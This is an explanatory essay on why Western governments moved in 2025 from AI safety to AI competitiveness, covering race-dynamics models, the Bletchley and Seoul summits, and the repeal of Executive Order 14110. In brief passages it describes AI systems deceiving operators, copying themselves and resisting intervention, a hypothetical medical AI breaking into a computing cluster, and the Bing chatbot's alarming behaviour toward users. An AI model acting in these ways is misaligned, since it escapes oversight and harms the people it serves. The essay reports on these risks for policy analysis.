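# Governments' 2025 turn from AI safety to AI competitiveness, and why it made safety researchers more pessimistic

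## Frontier AI, racing developers and the government measures of 2023–2024

In 2025 several Western governments shifted their AI policy, and their leaders, who had often discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems in 2023 and 2024, now talked mainly about winning. The United States repealed its main order on AI safety in January. In February an international summit in Paris, the successor to two summits on safety, focused mostly on opportunity. Britain removed the word "safety" from the name of the government body that tests advanced models, and the United States did the same a few months later. These changes reflect a competitiveness framing, in which officials judge an AI policy first by whether it helps their own country's firms stay ahead of rivals.

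The change mattered most to researchers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who had looked to governments to slow down the companies building it. Some of them ended 2025 more pessimistic. How much they had lost depends on what governments had put in place by the end of 2024, and most of those measures were weaker than the speeches about them suggested.

### What frontier developers do, and what could go wrong

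A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft letters, whereas older systems did one job each. The developer trains a model on an enormous quantity of data, refines it with further training, tests it and puts it on the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al.), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, reports that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres for this work. Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, and each company decided for itself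 what was safe enough.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI kills very many people or permanently escapes human control. The deaths might come through misuse, such as a novice using AI to build a weapon. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes loss of control as a point at which human overseers can no longer effectively constrain what a system does. It names deceiving operators, self-copying without help and adapting when people try to intervene as abilities worth testing for. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, acknowledged that the existence of some of these risks was "more contentious and polarising" than the harms AI already does.

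### Why a cautious firm may race

Even if everyone running a frontier developer takes these dangers seriously, they may still cut corners on safety, because a rival who does so may build more advanced AI first. This pressure on companies or countries is called race dynamics. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of it.

In a simple model of an AI race, two firms each try to build a very powerful AI before the other. Each firm's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and neither firm knows its own capability or its rival's. Each chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions take time, so the firm with the higher value of capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A firm gets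 1 if it builds a working system and 0 if there is a disaster or its rival succeeds.

A firm with no rival would choose a safety level of 1, since it loses nothing by being careful. If firms A and B both choose 1, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If A lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of finishing first rises to 59.5%, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. B's expected payoff falls to about 0.41, which gives B a reason to cut its safety too. Both keep cutting until a little more speed is no longer worth the added danger, which with these numbers happens at a safety level of 0.5. Each firm's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it was when both were careful, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

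In general, the firms settle at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. Here *n* is the number of firms, *μ* measures how much capability counts relative to risk-taking, and *e* is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, or how much a firm minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The example sets *μ* and *e* at 1. With five firms, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two firms and an enmity of one half, both take every precaution and the danger disappears.

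In the model, the danger depends on how badly each firm wants the other not to win and how much speed it can gain by skimping on safety, so the 50% is not a forecast. Both assumptions are open to dispute. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield acknowledge that arriving first is not always an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes and spending. If that holds for AI, firms have less reason to race.

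Another objection is that a disaster would ruin the firms too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when fear of that outcome is enough to stop firms from racing. Their two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of an event that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, the equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) is for both to hold back. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In theory, then, firms can restrain themselves without any government. Restraint is harder when firms can hide what they have built internally, because one that cheats can open up a lead before the other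 notices. The firms in the model also weigh only their own lost profits, so a risk too small to deter them could still be far too large for everybody else.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 participants in pairs and had them choose in each round between a Safe move worth one step and an Unsafe move worth one and a half. Unsafe moves also gave a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Participants tended to answer an Unsafe move with one of their own, and those who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than those ahead. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and the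 participants were not running AI companies, so the result is suggestive at most. It does fit what 1,171 employees of frontier developers wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

### Why a government might succeed where firms fail

Askell and her co-authors ask why drug companies, which also gain by getting to market early, do not race each other down to unsafe medicines. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability law and customers who can punish a bad product have raised the "bottom" to a level most people accept. A government can raise it because its rules bind all the competitors at once. In the two-firm example, a law holding both A and B to full precautions would double what each can expect to gain, from 0.25 to 0.5. Neither firm could achieve this alone, and both might welcome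 such a law.

Company leaders have said much the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange to build another model of the same problem.

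Governments can enforce rules on AI developers, but only up to a point. Askell and her colleagues warned in 2019 that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so strict rules in one country may lead countries to compete for their business, and that regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules. Rivals in different countries also have no common government, a problem that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises too. This is why so much of the hope rested on international summits.

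These measures are most usefully judged by whether they amount to state restraint, meaning government action taken for safety that makes a developer delay, change or stop something it would otherwise do.

### What governments did in 2023 and 2024

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a joint declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published on the UK government's website, says the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and explicitly mentions problems of control. This was new language for governments, and getting Washington and Beijing to sign the same text was an achievement. But the commitments were weak: the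 signatories "resolve" to work together and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and the declaration contains no binding duties, deadlines or inspections.

A smaller meeting on the second day dealt with testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use them. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies as taking part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China is not among the governments it lists.

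Britain set up its AI Safety Institute that same month to do the testing. The reasoning in its founding paper was sound. Most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, outsiders could not check the results, and some tests needed secret knowledge about weapons that only a state has. But the government also wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. Companies were to share information voluntarily.

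The United States announced its own institute in the same week. *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), a U.S. Department of Commerce press release, placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its job was to develop safety standards and provide places to test models. The release mentioned no power to demand a model or block its release. President Biden's executive order of a few days earlier did require developers of the largest models to report test results to the government, but neither institute could compel companies to do anything, so both could examine only what companies chose to hand over.

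Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their systems before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Some of the delay may have been practical, since six months is not long to set up a new kind of inspection, but the institute could only ask again.

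At the second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and, from China, Zhipu. Each promised to publish a frontier safety policy before the next summit. Such a policy, also called a responsible scaling policy, sets out which dangerous abilities would trigger which of the company's safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had outlined the idea in 2023. It suggested that companies assess the risks, set thresholds in advance, tie specific protections to each threshold, and be ready to pause if those protections are not in place.

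The strongest promise came in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Taken literally, that is a promise to drop out of the race. But the commitments were voluntary, and the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". They could also change their approach if they explained the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

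The commitments governments made at Seoul were no more binding. Ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Ten countries and the European Union backed the leaders' declaration, fewer than had backed the Bletchley declaration, and China was not among them.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, set legal duties for companies that supply AI in Europe and fines for those that break them.

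### A promise, a test and a rule

A developer might find, a week before launch, that its new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and that a rival is about to launch a similar model.

Under a voluntary commitment, a safety promise that no law enforces, the developer itself decides whether the finding crosses the line set in its policy. It may well delay, because public promises are embarrassing to break and employees hold their managers to them. But nothing stops it from deciding that the line was in the wrong place, and the temptation to do so is strongest when the rival is close.

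A safety institute with access to the model can test it independently before launch. Its testers may find a danger the company missed, and the government then learns of it before the public is exposed. The findings can persuade the company to reconsider the launch, but if they don't, the launch goes ahead.

A binding rule removes the choice from both a developer and its rival, provided the same law covers both. The usual comparison is with aviation, where a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until the regulator has certified it, regardless of a competitor's progress. In June 2026 Amodei used this comparison to argue that the government should require technical testing of frontier models, as it does for aircraft. Bengio and his co-authors found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most AI risk management was still voluntary.

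## Why many researchers expected governments to restrain developers

By the end of 2023 many people working on AI safety expected governments to restrain frontier developers, although the measures then in place left nearly every decision to the companies. They were betting on the direction of policy. Few of them wrote the argument out in full, but it needs five premises:

1. Governments will notice that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
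2. Once they notice, they will want to act, and will go on wanting to when it becomes costly.
3. They can turn that will into rules before the dangerous systems arrive.
4. The rules will bind the leading companies.
5. Companies and governments abroad will not undo the effect by carrying on regardless.

Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should have put the chance of all five holding at about one third. Partial success was still worth having, because a rule that covered only American firms might delay something dangerous by a few months, and some researchers' plans required little more than that.

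### Barnett's case that regulation would come by default

By the middle of 2023, governments had clearly noticed warnings about extinction from AI. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Even Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), who criticized the statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, pointed out that 10 Downing Street had invoked extinction risk and that a White House strategy document mentioned it.

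On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch, drew the strongest conclusion from all this. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023), he predicted that societies would adopt substantial AI regulation by default. He was arguing against what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, which he found in stories about AI catastrophe. In these stories, the public and its governments ignore the danger until the end, unless a small group of insiders rescues them.

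One of his examples was a scenario that Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had published the year before. In it, someone uses an AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and a medical AI breaks into a large computing cluster. People worry for a few days and then forget, as they do after an oil spill. Barnett agreed with Stefan Schubert that this reaction was implausible. People understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to worse ones, but a disaster caused by a new technology that gets stronger every year would frighten them much more.

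Barnett cited the year's events, including President Biden's executive order, the British summit, the extinction statement and an open letter calling for a pause. These came while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly touched the economy, so he expected the response to grow with the technology. He thought people plan ahead and often listen to experts, and that AI would improve visibly over years, letting researchers demonstrate problems before they became deadly. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might, for instance, require a developer to run its model through a simulation or question it after altering its internal settings.

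This forecast depends heavily on AI improving slowly enough for legislators to keep up, since laws take years. Older forecasts had predicted faster progress. In a 2011 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a small team in a basement whose program learns to rewrite itself and rapidly becomes far more intelligent. Barnett thought the literal version of this now looked very unlikely, and he was surely right, since the leading models came from companies that had raised billions of dollars. But gradual progress so far does not rule out a jump later. As one reader replied, AI that can do AI research without human help might improve faster than any regulator could respond.

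Because Barnett expected regulation anyway, he wanted safety advocates to put less effort into demanding it and more into getting it right. He cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as a warning. The US Congress passed it in 1998 with strong support from both parties. The law made it illegal to bypass technical copy protection even when no copying followed, and some critics blame it for discouraging cryptography research around the world while doing little to stop piracy.

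Many readers accepted the direction of Barnett's argument but disputed the cause. They said safety advocates had put enormous work into the policies of 2023, and that easing off would be a mistake if that work was the reason for the progress. Places where these advocates had little influence offer a rough test. By 2023 China had rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and the European Union had drafted its AI Act before most politicians had heard of extinction risk. This supports Barnett on regulation in general, but the parts of Biden's order that dealt with catastrophic risk did look like the work of people who worried about it. Some regulation probably comes by default, but it may not be the kind that addresses catastrophe.

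Others doubted that the talk would lead to much. One commenter asked how often such political attention had produced real action, and expected any action to be delayed and weakened. Another gave a 40% chance that by late 2025 respected safety researchers from different camps would call the executive order largely unhelpful or disappointing.

### Company promises as a first draft of the law

Developers could adopt frontier safety policies, which are rules they set for themselves, before governments passed any laws. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, explained how these voluntary rules might become binding on all developers. A few developers would write policies and gain experience in following them, while outsiders compared the policies and criticised the weak ones. Governments could then draw on working tests and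 a record of what had gone wrong when they wrote laws, and hire people with experience.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and said that it did not mean them as a substitute for regulation. It reworded its statement on this a month after publication because readers worried that the original would give the opposite impression. It also considered that if a careful company's rivals rushed ahead, the company might continue too, but only after it had exhausted other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its work was no longer safe, and keep pressing the authorities to limit all developers at once. This arrangement depends on a government willing to act, because otherwise it lets a company race as long as it is open about doing so.

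Paul Christiano, who did much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies, guessed in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. He added that people could still reasonably object to private companies running a 1% risk of extinction. He thought a global, enforced pause that also covered the production of computing hardware would reduce the risk further, but was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was unsure about a pause in the West alone, because hardware would keep accumulating, letting developers catch up faster once the pause ended, and some of the work would move to countries with laxer rules.

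Christiano said he supported company policies because he believed they made effective regulation more likely, and that he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made it less likely. His critics thought they did, because they feared that a government looking for something to announce would adopt the companies' own scheme, call it responsible and stop there. The next year's events were consistent with both views. The Seoul commitments came quickly, within eight months of METR's paper, but governments added no binding duties to them.

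The idea spread partly because people who disagreed about the danger could both accept it. Holden Karnofsky made this case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment has the form "if a model can do X, we will have protection Y in place". People can support one without believing that X is coming soon, as long as they think Y would be necessary if it came. Karnofsky noted that most discussion so far had concerned voluntary promises by companies, but he thought the framework could be useful beyond them. The news site Transformer wrote that these commitments closely resembled a policy blueprint proposed by several prominent academics, which would match possible developments in AI to government responses in advance. Lawmakers who had already agreed on a response would lose less time in an emergency.

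In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues (2023) argued directly for regulating the most advanced models to protect public safety. After the executive order, two of them, Anderljung and Korinek (2024), called for strong oversight and transparent reporting requirements in an article also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Many researchers hoped such rules could bind the leading firms, largely because the most dangerous systems would be expensive to build. If building one takes more than a billion dollars, perhaps fewer than twenty companies in the West can do it. A regulator can watch twenty companies, and each has a reason to report a rival that cheats. A government could also require permission for any project that uses more than a certain amount of computing power, which is easier to measure than how dangerous a program is. The argument weakens if better software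 lets small teams build these systems cheaply, and it never applied to governments that build them in secret.

### The plan of mid-2024

By mid-2024 these ideas had become part of a broader three-step plan, according to one researcher's April 2026 reconstruction. The first step was to buy time, mainly through conditional company commitments and red lines, meaning abilities that no developer should let a model acquire. The second was to build AI systems strong enough to speed up research but weak enough to control. These systems might double or triple researchers' productivity, and the methods for controlling them needed to work only up to that level of capability. The third was to use them to solve the remaining technical and policy problems before anyone built something stronger.

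Supporters of the plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future. They also assumed that humans would not solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably do what its developers intend, by themselves in the time available. A company that promises to stop when a model gains a dangerous ability needs evaluations, or tests for such abilities. Supporters also expected the results to create political will, because a politician who dismisses a theory may take notice when a test shows that a model can help with a biological weapon. They put a lot of effort into evaluations and into Anthropic, which they valued as a place to do research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a voice in decisions about AI.

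The plan needed governments mostly for its first step, because companies could make promises on their own but only a government could hold every competitor to them. The second step needed no government help beyond the time gained in the first. The third needed governments again, to enact the policy solutions that the AI systems helped to find. Under a fallback that needed no government, a careful developer would get far enough ahead to spend several months of its lead on safety. Supporters liked this much less, because it meant winning the race first.

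People put much less effort into the third step than into the other two, and many hoped to improvise it. By the time the researcher wrote the plan down, they had concluded that much of it had failed, but not that the cause was lost. Not everyone in the field had adopted the plan. One commenter associated it with Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and said that Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, had spent much of its effort making sure other plans could also go ahead.

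### The doubters, and what 2023 did to their case

Before 2023, many safety researchers expected nothing useful from governments. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) is the best-known statement of this doubt. A warning shot is a disaster bad enough to alarm people but small enough to leave time to act, and Nate Soares of MIRI thought COVID-19 had been one for biology. The pandemic had killed many millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet the US government was still funding gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Soares reasoned that this research should be far easier to stop than AI, because it depends heavily on public money, few people have a stake in it, and its danger is easy to explain. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument against it is less clear.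 If governments could not stop gain-of-function research, he saw little reason to trust them with AI.

He considered the reply that advisers who took such risks seriously were still young and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for it but doubted that wise advisers make much difference. He wrote that anyone relying on governments to start taking the risks seriously should explain why reasonable people would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

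Commenters under *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* answered parts of this argument well. Governments had responded forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the Y2K computer bug, and the United States had paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. How governments react depends on things like how sudden the harm is and whether it threatens the decision-makers personally. One commenter pointed out that campaigners outside the safety field expect a significant reform to take six to ten years, so two years after a pandemic was early to declare failure. A British reader had found it surprisingly easy to influence pandemic policy. Soares's defenders replied that AI is harder than any of these problems, so a government would need to perform better than any government ever had. One failure in biology seems weak evidence that government action is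 hopeless in general, but none of these replies rebuts the point about commercial interests.

The biology case also offers some evidence against the optimists' view. Before the pandemic, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research because of its dangers, but it lifted the moratorium after three years.

Others questioned whether people would recognise a warning. In early 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, behaved alarmingly with users. The essayist Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, concluded from the reaction that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot comes before anything terrible has happened, so anyone who prefers to can call it a minor bug.

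Others thought governments might well act and make things worse. Rules written in a panic could be hard to undo. The strictest rules would probably come in the places with the most careful developers, and would slow those developers more than the reckless ones. A disaster might also convince politicians of AI's power and make them want more of it, or lead a government to take over the technology and build it less carefully. Barnett's worries about badly aimed laws were similar. By April 2024, he was using *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a running thread of short posts, to list reasons he was more optimistic about AI than most of his peers and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

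The events of 2023 changed some doubters' minds, most visibly at MIRI. In January, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its technical research. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had attended a US Senate forum in autumn 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking attendees for their probability of doom. MIRI had not expected anything like this at the start of that year. But the shift also reflected pessimism about technical research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the institute had become less hopeful about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop frontier development for a very long time.

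MIRI's new goal, an international halt, needed all five premises in their most demanding form, because a halt fails if even one capable country stays outside it. MIRI called such efforts "very unlikely to save us" but pursued them because every other plan looked worse. If governments were unwilling to halt development, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project if they later decided to. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote. She did not expect substantial regulation within one to three years and thought MIRI could do more good with research to support safety standards.

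The events of 2023 disproved the sceptics' claim that governments would not notice, and weakened the claim that officials would never discuss extinction seriously. They did much less to settle doubts about political will, timing and rivals abroad, because no government had yet had to choose between safety and something else it badly wanted. Biden's executive order, the most ambitious American measure, also had a weakness that some people saw at the time. Three days before Biden signed it, one prominent advocate of company safety policies wrote that he would consider a pause on AI development bad if it rested on executive orders that the next party in power was likely to overturn.

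## The United States repeals its 2023 order

President Biden's executive order lasted just under fifteen months. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. By then agencies had finished some of the work under the order, left some in draft, and done some under other laws that the repeal did not affect.

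### What Order 14110 required of developers

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Much of it concerned everyday uses of AI, such as screening job and housing applications, and only a short part dealt with frontier developers. In that part, Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or planned to train (Federal Register, 2023). This meant a general-purpose model that was good at seriously dangerous tasks, or would be after slight modification. Examples of these tasks were helping a non-expert make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report such models even if they had added safeguards.

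Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from attackers. They had to say who held the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need in order to copy a trained model. They had to hand over the results of their red-team tests, in which people look for ways to make a model do harm. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, this requirement covered any tests they had run on biological weapons, software attacks, influencing real or virtual events, and self-copying. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to say where it was and how powerful it was.

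Nobody can know before training exactly how dangerous a model will be, so Biden used computing power as a stand-in. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (additions and multiplications), or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, which in 2023 would have taken roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the best on sale. A cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and considerably longer in practice.

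The legal power for the main safety duty in Biden's order came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Act allows the government to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony to find out whether American industry can support the military. In the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Commerce officials reasoned that makers of weapons, intelligence equipment and security software would build on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could misuse them. They added that the Act treats the international competitiveness of American industry as part of national defence, so the safety duty rested partly on an argument about competitiveness.

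Reporting started before any permanent rule existed. On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it thought were building such models. By October, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), companies had told officials about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. In September the department had proposed to make reporting routine. Every three months, a company would declare any training run above the threshold that it planned for the next six months, and it would then have 30 days to answer officials' questions. Officials expected this to take the companies about 5,000 hours a year in total.

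The 2023 order did not give officials the power to block a model's release. A company could report that its model gave real help to someone making a pathogen, and then release it the next day.

### The repeal, step by step

Trump revoked the order on his first day through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled a long list of Biden's decisions. The AI order is the 59th of 78 items, between one on COVID vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening paragraph, Trump complained about diversity programmes, border policy, climate policy and regulation in general. He gave no reason that concerned AI. The same day he froze new federal regulations, which stopped agencies from finishing the rules they had in draft.

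Three days later he gave his reason in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Cancelling an executive order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it, so Trump told his advisers to review all of that work and have agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. He also gave them 180 days to write an action plan. Some accounts, including the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), attribute the repeal to this second order, but Trump had already repealed Order 14110 three days earlier.

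That week David Robusto, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, went through the consequences in ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*. He concluded that the immediate impact was limited. The main provisions fared as follows:

| Provision | Position in January 2025 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of developers' training plans and test results | Companies had answered it in 2024 | Ended with the order |
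| Quarterly reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations | Draft rule, September 2024 | Officials never finalised it |
| Reports from cloud companies on foreigners training large models | Draft rule, January 2024 | Officials never finalised it |
| Government guidance on testing and managing AI risks | Complete, but voluntary | Mostly survived |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | A condition of federal research funding | Survived as a policy, though Trump ordered a rewrite in May 2025 |
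| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | In force | The White House budget office replaced them in April 2025 |
| Pilot scheme giving researchers access to computing power | Running | Survived, with plans to extend it |

The US safety institute is missing from the table because the Commerce Department set it up under older powers, not under Biden's order. It survived the repeal under a new name. Trump did not mention it in either order, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out at the time.

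The two draft rules were the only provisions that would have placed lasting duties on AI companies, and neither was finalized. Most of what remained was either voluntary or applied to others, such as researchers who buy DNA.

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the plan Trump had asked for, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI and must win it as it won the space race. The plan calls for agencies to find and remove rules that slow AI down, and for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, opened under Biden. It criticises Order 14110 because the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Biden's supporters did hope that more regulation would follow, but the word "foreshadowed" implies that the order itself was not very onerous.

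### Defining competitiveness framing

Competitiveness framing means judging AI policy first by whether it helps a country's firms lead their rivals. Almost every government wants its firms to do well, but officials who use this framing give that lead priority. They may also care about safety or jobs, but not enough to slow domestic firms compared with foreign ones. Speeches are therefore weak evidence of the framing, and decisions in which safety conflicted with the lead are better evidence.

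Biden's Order 14110 and Trump's Order 14179 both set American leadership in AI as a goal. Biden wrote that leadership was "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and also meant building safeguards and working on them with other countries, including competitors. Trump's order omits that qualification. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, described the wider change in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) as a move from risk and safety to "AI opportunity and national self-interest". Only the part about national self-interest is competitiveness framing, because a government can promote AI opportunity, such as better hospitals, without having a rival in mind.

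The competitiveness framing is different from deregulation, although the two usually went together in 2025. Deregulation removes rules, and people favour it for many reasons, including a general dislike of government. The competitiveness framing can also lead to new rules that burden companies. For example, Trump's advisers proposed new export controls on parts for chip-making machines and wanted to explore using features in advanced chips to check which country the chips were in.

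Governments subsidise industry for many reasons, such as helping firms compete, saving jobs in a particular region, or supporting safety research that no company would fund. They can also subsidise firms and still ask them to report on safety. Biden signed the CHIPS Act, which gave billions of dollars to chip factories, in 2022, and the next year he signed Order 14110, which asked firms for safety reports.

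The most important distinction here is between putting a country's lead in AI first and being indifferent to risk. Someone can believe that advanced AI is very dangerous and still put the lead first, perhaps because they think the danger is smaller if their own country develops it before its rivals. The distinction affects what might change an official's mind. A test showing that a new model can break into power stations could matter a lot to an official who puts the lead first, because an enemy could use the model or steal it, but it would matter little to one who doesn't care about risk.

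### The Action Plan's passages on evaluation and biosecurity

Much of the Action Plan (archived in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents) deals with the dangers of AI, not only with winning. Trump's advisers wrote that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological and nuclear weapons, and they wanted the government to test frontier models for these risks. They also admitted that the inner workings of frontier AI are poorly understood, and proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does) and on controlling AI systems. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, was enthusiastic about both. He works at the Institute for Law & AI, which studies how law could reduce the risks of advanced AI, so his approval carries some weight.

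These passages show that the advisers were not indifferent to risk, but they still fit a competitiveness framing. The advisers wanted tests partly because America leads in AI, so the dangers in its models are likely to appear later in its adversaries' models. They wanted interpretability because the military can't rely on systems it can't predict. They proposed to test models "in partnership with" the developers, with no power to compel a test or act on a bad result.

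Biosecurity fits the turn away from safety less neatly. The advisers warned that AI might help malicious people make pathogens, and their proposal was in one respect stricter than Biden's. His order required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed a screening framework, but a supplier's own statement that it did so could be enough. The Action Plan called for real enforcement. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* also found the provision on testing frontier models consistent with a Biden-era national security memorandum. Concern about biological weapons therefore survived the change of government, and it was easy to keep because DNA screening places some burden on laboratories and suppliers but does not slow any AI company.

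The definition can be refuted, although a sceptic could object that any safety measure in the plan can be explained away as useful or cheap. It would be refuted, for a particular decision, if officials held back an American model because it was dangerous, at a real cost to the company that made it. The Action Plan does not propose this, but the administration later did something close to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Competitiveness framing describes the policy of 2025 well, but the same officials do not always have to follow it.

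### Selling chips to a rival

Chip exports are a harder test. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips. American companies design the best ones, and since October 2022 the US government had kept the most powerful out of China. Anyone who cared only about building the strongest AI before China would have kept those restrictions. Trump's advisers wrote in July 2025 that denying adversaries this computing power was a matter of strategic competition and national security.

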